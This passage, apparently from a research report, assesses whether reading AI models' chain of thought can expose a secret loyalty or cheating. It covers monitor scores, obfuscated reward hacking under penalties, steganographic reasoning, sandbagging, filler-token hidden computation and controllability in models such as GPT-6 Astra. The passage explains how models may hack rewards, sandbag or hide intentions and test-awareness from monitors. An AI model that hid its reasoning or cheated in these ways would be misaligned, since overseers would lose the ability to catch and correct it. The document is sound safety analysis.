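*Lie to Me* compared the reasoning with the final answer across several model families and found that the reasoning often showed awareness of a hint that the answer didn't mention. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found a similar gap by inserting thoughts into the models' reasoning. The models could act on misaligned thoughts and then give innocent-looking explanations. In both studies, the raw trace would give an auditor evidence missing from the answer.

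*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to counting a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it fails to mention a hint. That standard assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out in full as a series of steps. Many influences act at once inside a transformer, and any short text will leave some out. This is a fair defence of the models' honesty, but it does little to help an auditor. If a model favours a politician and its reasoning omits him, the auditor is missing that clue whether the omission was meant to deceive or was only for brevity.

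### METR's harder hints

METR responded to these findings by arguing that the hints were too easy. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it within a single forward pass, so there is no strong reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the hint. METR also noted that, with multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses could be mistaken for secret use of a hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions without hints, the model got 52 wrong, then got 16 of those right on a second attempt. Anthropic's later work corrected for guessing, but METR doubts that the correction accounts for a model that guesses after ruling out one or two options.

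METR built its own test from difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and gave models clues to the answers. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without help, so a model that then gave the right number had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, and others hid it behind a calculation or a riddle in an email. METR measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing any reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring reasoning if the model managed this at most 1% of the time.

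It also relaxed the standard so that a chain of thought passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. A chain of thought that attributes 8 × 2 to a dream and then considers 16 + 7 gives a false source for the numbers, but it still passes because a reader can follow the calculation.

Of 21,272 runs in which the clue required reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed this standard, and the model may have solved the problem honestly even in those. This strongly supports one part of the argument from serial steps, that when a model needs the text to process something, the processing appears in the text.

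METR then gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem, the reasoning and the output, and asked it to decide whether a model had used a clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught 99% when the clue was one the model could use at a glance. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models less transparent, but none of the runs they produced evaded the detector. They used only prompts, so their failure doesn't show what training could do.

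The detector had an advantage that an auditor looking for a loyalty would lack. A correct answer to a competition problem normally comes with a derivation, so if the derivation is missing or strange, the answer must have come from somewhere else. For a recommendation to hire one competent paving firm over another, anyone would expect only a paragraph about price and delivery dates. METR names sycophancy, bias in reading job applications and subtle changes of behaviour under evaluation as simple behaviours that the reasoning might not reveal. Many of a loyal model's small favours are similarly simple.

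The test was also artificial in ways that probably helped the detector. METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the runs with and without clues came from different kinds of prompts. A real monitor would have to tell loyal answers from honest ones to the same kind of request.

### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

A monitor that misses many secrets may still be the best one available. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which accompanied the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared monitors that were given only a model's chain of thought with monitors that were given only its actions and final answer. The comparison covered 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, researchers changed something in the model's situation and tested whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In the second, the monitor had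 to identify which of several known routes the model had taken to a solution. In the third, it had to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the good ones scores

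0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

OpenAI calls the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate g-mean², because it is the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time if only one answer in a thousand is disloyal.

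On this measure, METR's detector scores 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. Kaplan's classifier scores about 0.57 when applied to the reasoning of the model version trained entirely on harmful advice. The tasks differ too much to rank the two monitors, but the gap gives some idea of how much a monitor's score depends on what it has to detect.

A monitor with a high score can still leave an auditor with many false alarms to check. If a model gives 10,000 answers and ten of them serve its principal, the monitor that scores 0.855 would flag nine of the ten, along with about 500 honest answers.

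In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did substantially better when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Letting the monitors themselves think longer helped more when they could see the chain of thought. Asking a model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped, but mainly when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply.

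Sycophancy was the weak spot, with very low monitorability on an evaluation that tested whether a monitor could see that a model was shaping its moral judgements to please a user. This may be the closest of OpenAI's tests to a loyal model doing small favours, since in both cases the model slants a judgement that could honestly have gone either way. None of the models had a planted secret, and the 2025 results may overstate how well a monitor can read newer, less monitorable models such as GPT-6 Astra.

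Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found a further problem with such scores. One evaluation tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The model largely stopped sandbagging as its training went on, but the monitors seemed to get much worse at detecting it. The researchers had sampled each problem 30 times with the incentive to sandbag and 30 times without. Some problems showed a difference between the two conditions only by chance, and the monitors were marked down for failing to explain it.

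To fix this, they used some of the samples to decide whether a problem showed a real effect, and the rest to score the monitor. Too few problems qualified in the later stages of training for any score to be worth reporting. Similarly, if a model has a dormant loyalty and never acts on it during the tests, those tests can't measure whether a monitor would catch it.

### How many clean traces are enough

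An auditor doesn't need every trace to leak. Suppose a loyal model mentions its secret in 1% of relevant traces, meaning traces from conversations in which the loyalty is active. The chance that n independent relevant traces contain no mention at all is 0.99ⁿ. For 300 traces,

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. As a rule of thumb, if the model leaks at a rate q, it takes about 3/q relevant traces to reach 95%. A leak rate of one in a thousand requires 3,000 of them, which is still cheap to generate. This is the best argument for reading reasoning at scale, because the model has to keep quiet every time and the auditor needs only one slip.

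The calculation depends on the word "relevant". If only a fraction a of the auditor's conversations activate the loyalty, the chance of seeing a mention in N conversations is

1 − (1 − aq)ᴺ

Lamerton and Roger trained three further versions of their 7B model on data in which the loyalty made up a smaller share. These versions acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of conversations that met the activating condition. Petri, an automated auditing agent, then held 100 conversations with each version. The loyalty activated in three of the 300 conversations, and in all three Petri already had both the politician's identity and the activating condition.

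If these models had written out their reasoning and leaked in 1% of relevant traces, only three of the auditor's 300 traces could have contained a leak. The chance of finding one would have been about 3% instead of 95%, and the auditor would have needed about 30,000 conversations to get back to 95%. For the sleeper agents, no number of prompts dated 2023 would have helped.

The traces also have to be independent. Kaplan found that rewording the same question, instead of asking independent ones, made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. As a rough guide, 300 such traces may be worth only 100 independent ones, which lowers the chance of at least one mention to 63%. Someone also has to recognise the mention. At METR's false-alarm rate, 300 traces would produce about 11 wrong flags, compared with an average of three real mentions.

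Systematic silence is harder to deal with than a low leak rate. Silence may be a lasting property of the model, in which case no relevant trace will reveal the secret. Quoting a leak rate of 1% instead assumes that each trace has an independent chance of revealing it. A model could be consistently silent because it can act on its loyalty without written reasoning, because it always writes a plausible justification, or because someone penalised revealing text during training. Training a model to deny a secret when asked directly, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) did, doesn't necessarily keep the secret out of its reasoning.

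Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is loyal to someone. If every loyal model leaked in 1% of relevant traces, 300 clean traces would lower that chance to about 0.5%. If the auditor instead thinks that half of all loyal models never leak and the rest leak in 1% of relevant traces, the same 300 clean traces would lower it only to 5.5%, and a million more would bring it no lower than 5.3%.

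## How training can clean up the reasoning and leave the behaviour

A model with a secret loyalty may never mention it in its written reasoning because training has penalised reasoning that revealed it. Developers can cause this kind of omission while trying to stop bad behaviour. For example, if they lower a model's reward each time a monitor detects it planning to cheat, the model may stop writing down the plan but continue to cheat.

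### What the penalty teaches

For example, a model might be learning to write computer programs while a grader runs a few tests on each one. Honest work scores 0.4 on average. The model can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which always scores 1. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and deducts 1 if it mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Reward for the task | Deduction | Total |
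|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the deduction, open and silent cheating would both earn a reward of 1, so training would still push the model towards cheating, but not towards keeping silent about it. With the deduction, silent cheating earns the most and open cheating the least.

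Early in training, the penalty can look like a success. Suppose the model starts by working honestly in 70% of its attempts, cheating openly in 28% and cheating silently in 2%. Its average reward is

0.70 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.30

Most reinforcement learning makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the model's current average and less likely if it scores below. Honest work scores above the initial average of 0.30, so at first it becomes more common while open cheating declines. But silent cheating scores much further above the average, and it raises the average as it spreads. Once silent cheating is more than two-thirds as common as open cheating, the average passes honest work's score of 0.4, and training starts to discourage honest work.

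Training would favour honesty if silent cheating earned less than 0.4. Say that silent cheating succeeds in a fraction s of attempts, and that a separate check of the finished program catches it in a fraction c and deducts 1. Honest work then pays better when

s − c < 0.4

If silent cheating always succeeds, the check has to catch more than 60% of it for honest work to earn more. If the model can't cheat reliably without writing down a plan, s may fall below 0.4, and honest work earns more even without a check. Making the model better at honest work also helps. If honest work earned 0.9, catching slightly more than 10% of silent cheating would be enough, even if it always succeeded. Training can reinforce only what the model does, so the model may also stay honest because it never happens to try silent cheating.

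A model that does small favours for a politician is a hard case on both counts. The favours take little reasoning, so s is high, and c is low because no test shows that a favour such as choosing a respectable paving firm was the wrong decision.

Obfuscated reasoning is reasoning that no longer shows an intention the model still acts on. Despite the name, the model need not have decided to hide anything. It may only have lost the habit of writing certain thoughts down. According to Schulz, OpenAI researchers found in March 2025 that training against a monitor somewhat reduced unwanted behaviour, but could also make models stop reasoning about the behaviour while continuing it.

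### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026) have since described, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

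During training, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. Both figures are relative changes. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If hacks increased in line with the suspicious features, then roughly every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown the problem more than halving, even though openly mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. A careful reader could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end.

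In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in the first run, although Google was analysing an existing run, not a designed experiment. Dragan and Popa's post gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

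Reward hacks differ from a secret loyalty in that training rewards them. A recommendation that serves the politician may score no higher than an honest one, because the grader can't tell the two apart. If both score 0.4 and the monitor deducts 1 for any mention of the politician, an openly loyal attempt scores −0.6, while a silently loyal one scores the same as honest work. Training then discourages the mention, but once the mention is gone, nothing in the reward discourages the loyalty. Training might still weaken the loyalty at first, because penalising openly loyal attempts makes both their reasoning and their answers less likely.

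### When the model needs the text

Google's model may not have needed to write about its hacks. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (NeurIPS 2025), Skaf and colleagues instead penalised particular strings of text in reasoning that the models needed for the task. The models replaced the penalised strings but kept using the same underlying method. When the penalised strings belonged to a wider class, the models also replaced members of that class that hadn't appeared in training.

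According to the argument from serial steps, long reasoning has to pass through the text. Here it still did, but the assumption that a monitor would recognise it was wrong. The spread to new cases also means that an auditor can't assume a model still writes plainly about every subject that nobody penalised.

A few strings are much less to hide than a whole intention, though. To hide a long plan about coalition talks, a model would have to obscure the purpose of every step and still be able to use its own notes. The experiment doesn't show whether training could teach a model to do this as easily.

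### Spillover from answers

Training can also change reasoning that no grader sees. Schulz, drawing on work by Marks and colleagues, calls this feedback spillover and describes two ways it can happen.

In conditional spillover, training pressure on the answer also changes the reasoning, because the reasoning affects which answer follows. For example, someone might train a model to deny favouring a politician, using a grader that sees only the answer and gives 1 for a denial and 0 for an admission. If the model admits the loyalty 30% of the time when its reasoning mentions the politician and 2% of the time when it doesn't, reasoning that mentions him gets an average reward of 0.70, and other reasoning gets 0.98. Training therefore makes the mentions rarer, even though the grader never sees them.

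This pressure can fade before the mentions disappear. If the model learns to deny the loyalty whatever it has just written, it gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning mentions the loyalty. The model would then deny the loyalty to users while still writing about it in its reasoning, which is the outcome an auditor would hope for.

The other route is parametric spillover, which can occur because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training that makes a statement less probable in answers may also make it less probable in reasoning, even if the model wrote no reasoning during training. In Schulz's example, penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can also suppress discussion of cheating in its chain of thought while the cheating continues.

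Developers could close the second route by having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer. According to Schulz, Marks and colleagues have partly demonstrated this design. It takes more computing power because it requires training more than one model. The first route would stay open if the reasoning model's reward still depended on the answer.

Ordinary training on answers may also cause spillover. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training final answers to look good can put some pressure on the reasoning before them. People who rate answers can add to this pressure if they also see the reasoning, because their ratings may teach a grader to prefer answers that tend to follow pleasant-looking thoughts. The grader would pass on this preference even without seeing any reasoning.

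In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. It suspects the main cause is that Anthropic's models don't sharply distinguish the space for thinking from the output, and sometimes think in the output. Training on the output would then partly be training on the reasoning.

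### Whether denial in answers silences the reasoning

If spillover works as Schulz describes, training a model to deny a loyalty in its answers may also quiet its reasoning.

There are also reasons to expect a trained secret to show in the reasoning. OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to treat its chain of thought as a private space where its thoughts won't be punished. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also notes that unsupervised reasoning, like a model's internal activations, may contain things that training rewards the model for leaving out of its answers. After training that graded only its answers, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini mentioned a "bad boy" persona. But in Chua and colleagues' models, which had no reasoning in their training, the traces often contained only a harmless-looking justification.

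The most important difference is probably what the training penalised. The o3-mini grader rewarded bad advice but had no reason to penalise a model for admitting to a bad character, so the training gave the model a persona without discouraging it from mentioning one. Training a model to deny its loyalty penalises the kind of sentence an auditor hopes to find in the reasoning. The o3-mini leaks are therefore weak evidence about a model that has learned to deny its secret.

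The effect also depends on whether the model reasons during this training, because conditional spillover needs some reasoning to act on. If the model learns its denials from answers alone, the effect can reach its reasoning only through the shared weights. It will probably be weaker if the model treats thinking and answering as very different kinds of writing. A model that often thinks in its answers would show a stronger effect.

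Redwood expects training against the reasoning to remove mostly thoughts that a model doesn't need to write down, so the outcome would also depend on the task. Small favours to the politician would disappear from the reasoning sooner than long calculations about coalition talks. Skaf and colleagues' result makes this less reassuring, because their models kept using the written reasoning for the task and changed only its wording.

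### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they accidentally let graders see the reasoning of major models. Redwood's account of Anthropic's errors draws partly on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of that model's training episodes, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it.

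A separate error had already affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. The company returned to the subject in August 2026, in a section of its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up that section as saying that Anthropic exposed the reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

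Redwood thinks the 8% error would have been easy to find. Someone could have read 100 random samples of what the graders received, and the chance that at least one came from an affected episode would have been

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ > 0.999

The same check has only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of episodes. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a random attempt and seeing whether the reward changes, a test that developers could run on a much larger scale.

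It is unclear how much these errors affected Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. Anthropic detected the suspicion with tools that examine the model's internals. A model can leave a suspicion unwritten for many reasons, so this figure alone doesn't show that the errors were responsible. Redwood doesn't think the errors are the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning.

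OpenAI investigated its own error in more detail. It built a system to automatically detect training on reasoning and used it to scan past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Redwood reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's findings, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

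Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. A grader that saw it agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. The model's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score either. It also described experiments in which deliberate pressure on the reasoning failed to change various properties of the text. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

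This evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added for Redwood's reviewer. It rules out a large, obvious effect, but OpenAI's measurements could have missed a small and specific one. The reviewer imagines that the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and that the grader lowered the reward only for those. Since that grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, the penalty would reach 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer roughly guesses, the penalised attempts would still contain about 150 million tokens.

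In that scenario, the model might learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed as informative as before, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer thinks it is plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly worrying. OpenAI's experiments don't rule this out, because training may change some properties of the reasoning much faster than others.

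A secret loyalty would be just as rare and specific a subject, so a good general score is little help in telling whether a model has stopped mentioning one. Even in the imagined case, the reviewer expects that the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do serious damage. But it would no longer show the aim when the model did nothing about it, and for a loyal model that mostly does small favours, those occasions could supply most of the evidence.

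### Whether developers should ever train on reasoning

One response is a rule that reasoning must never affect the reward. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief recommends a softer version, in which developers prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because public attention would pressure them to sanitise it. Keeping the reasoning private protects it from that pressure, but outside auditors then depend on the company to show it to them.

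The main argument for a strict rule against using a monitor in training is that the monitor can't easily be both a source of reward and an independent test. Reasoning that shows no sign of a secret may mean that the model has nothing to report, but if training rewarded such reasoning, the model may only have learned to write it. A clear rule would also have prevented the confusion over Opus 4 and would give colleagues a reason to question anyone, including an insider, who let a grader see the reasoning.

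*Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes the main argument on the other side. It considers it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could substantially improve how models behave. If the improvement were dramatic and the loss of monitorability small, a developer might reasonably accept the trade, but an unconditional commitment not to supervise the reasoning would rule it out. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that future research may favour supervising the reasoning even if this makes it less monitorable.

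A complete ban would also stop some training that helps readers. Schulz notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewards its models for keeping their reasoning in a consistent language. This makes the reasoning easier to read and doesn't directly punish a model for disclosing anything. The evidence from Google and from Skaf and colleagues concerns penalties on particular content, so it supports a rule against those penalties much better than a rule against all training on reasoning. Schulz warns, though, that even rewards for clear language could encourage innocent-looking text that hides what the model is doing.

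The reviewer at Redwood thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on the rule, because reasoning can become uninformative in other ways. Spillover can happen even when no grader reads the reasoning. Developers also train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a model may pick up uninformative reasoning from an older one even if its own training followed the rule. Both effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

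The rule also doesn't cover what developers do after reading the reasoning. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, and ten have a hidden aim. Seven of the ten mention it in their reasoning and three don't. If the company discards the seven, the share of remaining versions with a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 3%, which improves safety. But the company can't find the last three by reading more of their reasoning, because they don't mention the aim there.

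## How much models can leave out of their reasoning

A model's hidden aim can be missing from its written reasoning because the model didn't need to write about it, or because the model can keep it out of the reasoning it does need to write. Researchers measure these two abilities separately. Silent reasoning capacity is how difficult a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Controllability is how well a model can shape or omit content in its reasoning when told to.

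In the paving example, silent reasoning capacity determines whether the loyal model can work out how to help the brother's firm before it writes anything. If the plan is too long for that, controllability affects whether the model can write its notes without mentioning the politician.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that monitoring works at all because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to. At the end of 2025, models looked weak both at doing difficult tasks without written reasoning and at suppressing information. Both abilities have since grown, and grew sharply in GPT-6 Astra.

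### Solving problems without writing

To measure silent reasoning capacity, researchers make a model answer a problem at once, with no room for working. They usually express the problem's difficulty as the time a person would need. One common way to summarise the results is to fit a curve such as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as problems get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 40 minutes and b is 1, the model solves 80% of ten-minute problems and 20% of problems that take 160 minutes. A horizon is therefore not a wall, and a model will sometimes manage silently what it usually can't.

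UK AISI published estimates in human minutes on 2 December 2026, together with the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had reached about six minutes. If both figures are 50% horizons and b is 1, the earlier model would solve about 13% of the 40-minute problems. In the technical report behind the post, Taylor and colleagues say that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated.

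The minutes are estimates of difficulty, and the jump may be partly an artefact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, included an earlier estimate from UK AISI and warned that contamination might have inflated it. Contamination means that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. It would matter a great deal here, because a model can recall an answer without reasoning. UK AISI also had limited time to run those tests and couldn't complete its evaluations of Astra working as an agent.

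A model that can silently do forty minutes' worth of competition mathematics also can't necessarily do as much scheming silently. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, so their silent capacity may be lower for working out which coalition agreement suits a politician. The increase in silent capacity hardly matters for small favours, since older models could already choose a paving firm without written reasoning, but it matters for plans of medium length. A person might need half an hour to find a tender requirement that excludes a particular rival, and a model that can do this silently no longer has to write the note about the night crew.

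A model can also do useful work when the text before its answer is meaningless. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. They placed the same filler text before the answer to every question, so it carried no information about the problem. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without getting worse at its main task, and a monitor reading the text would have found no sign of the condition.

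The tasks were artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could escape a monitor this way while misbehaving. Some of the gain may not come from extra computation. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, an open model, the gain remained when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using the question. Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation gave Qwen3-235B a benefit from filler that lasted beyond training. The hidden condition was far simpler than a loyalty, but the result shows that a model can pursue a second objective that its text doesn't mention.

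### Controllability in March 2026

The standard test of controllability gives a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning. The model might have to solve a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason only in lowercase letters. Its score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced this test in March 2026, with more than 13,000 tasks built from existing benchmarks in science, general knowledge, tool use and programming.

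The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't misunderstood the instructions. They were much better at controlling their answers. Lee, He and colleagues report in their own summary, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its final output and 2.7% of the time in its reasoning.

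Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, though the benefit of size tapered off, and all models had less control the longer they reasoned. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control, which helps the monitor. The score of a small open OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during this training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new ones.

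OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also said nobody understood why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It began reporting the scores for each new model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Controllability after Astra

Six months later the scores were far higher. The system card reports that Astra complied with the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's advantage on the same set of problems is probably larger when length isn't held fixed, because it tends to write less and shorter reasoning is easier to control.

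Length matters because one slip is enough to fail. If a model complies in a fraction q of traces of about 1,000 tokens, and is equally likely to slip at every point, it complies over n tokens with probability

q^(n/1000)

For Astra at 10,000 tokens, this gives 0.609¹⁰, or about 0.7%. At these constant rates, GPT-5.5 Thinking would slip about once every 250 tokens, Sol once every 550 and Astra once every 2,000. Real models may not slip at a constant rate, but UK AISI's results also suggest that leaving out specified content is harder in longer reasoning. According to Ifeng Tech, UK AISI found that recent models do this better than older ones, but that it is still very difficult for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

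This should reassure an auditor less than it might seem to, because a rule about lowercase letters applies to every word, whereas a loyal model has something to leave out only when its principal is relevant to the task. Suppose that happens five times in a trace of 10,000 tokens, and the model omits the principal 90% of the time. The probability that the trace never mentions the principal is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

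Models other than Astra also have high controllability, including older ones. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any of the models then current. Nobody noticed when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Gemini models, including weaker ones, generally have more control than OpenAI's. The 15.4% ceiling in the March study therefore applies only to the 13 models it tested, and an auditor can't assume that an untested model has little control.

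According to the system card, monitors caught less of Astra's cheating when the prompt told Astra to be less monitorable than when the prompt told it to be more monitorable. But asking for more monitorable reasoning didn't seem to make Astra more monitorable than normal, so an auditor probably can't make up for the lost evidence just by asking such a model to write more openly.

### What drives the two abilities

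OpenAI has since tried to separate the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data on models' capacity for silent reasoning and on controllability (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and data generated by other models could increase controllability.

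They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which says how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where tᵢ is the i-th token and p is the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of eight means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and lowering it is the whole purpose of pretraining. So if lower perplexity brings more silent reasoning, developers can't avoid the side effect simply by dropping some optional step.

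draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship and argues that improvements in perplexity reliably increase what a model can do without verbalising its reasoning. The post asks all leading developers to publish how the two quantities relate in their models, as OpenAI has done. Changes to the architecture can raise silent capacity further, so holding perplexity still wouldn't necessarily stop its growth.

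The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which such training reduced control. The kind of training may explain the difference. The small OLMo model practised only mathematics, where there was no reason to grade style. Leading models now also train on talking to people and other models and using tools, and they are often rewarded for following detailed instructions about text. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the March study, has said that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier OpenAI models. Whatever the reason, the March result no longer supports a general claim that more reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to control.

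Training on model-generated data might increase a model's control over its written reasoning because the model learns from the examples that reasoning can be polished, but this is only a guess.

Wang, Low and colleagues call silent capacity and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that scaling models up will make them harder to monitor through their reasoning. For the same reason, results from experiments on planted secrets become a less reliable guide to newer models. A loyalty that shows in the reasoning of a 2025 model might not show in that of a model with six times the silent horizon, even if it was installed in the same way.

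### The dispute over Astra

When OpenAI released Astra, outside researchers disagreed with the company about why the model was harder to monitor. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 joint paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how easily their models can be monitored. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice, such a report is filed with the EU's AI Office.

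OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to models becoming more capable. Korbak said the cause was a jump in intelligence, not direct training pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. Pachocki gave several causes in *An Alien Mind*. Better pretraining has made models smarter without verbalised reasoning, and they have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They also work in more complex settings, where their reasoning is mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between private reasoning and graded text.

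That last factor is a kind of training pressure, much like the spillover Schulz describes. So even OpenAI's explanation isn't purely about capability, although the company denies grading Astra's reasoning directly.

Critics think the decline is too large for capability alone to explain. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which makes Astra look normal. When draganover refitted the line without Astra, the model's silent capacity was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark. The spread around a trend fitted to a modest number of models is itself uncertain, and contamination could account for some of the gap, so the figure doesn't imply odds of billions to one. The gap is still hard to explain as steady progress along a known trend.

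Architecture is the most obvious possible cause, because Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. OpenAI thinks this had little effect, and Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth limits how large the effect could have been. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was less worried about Astra than about future models. He argued that if developers scaled up this kind of hidden computation, models might come to reason almost entirely outside the text. The November finding that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning supports the critics on the direction of the effect, but not on its size in Astra.

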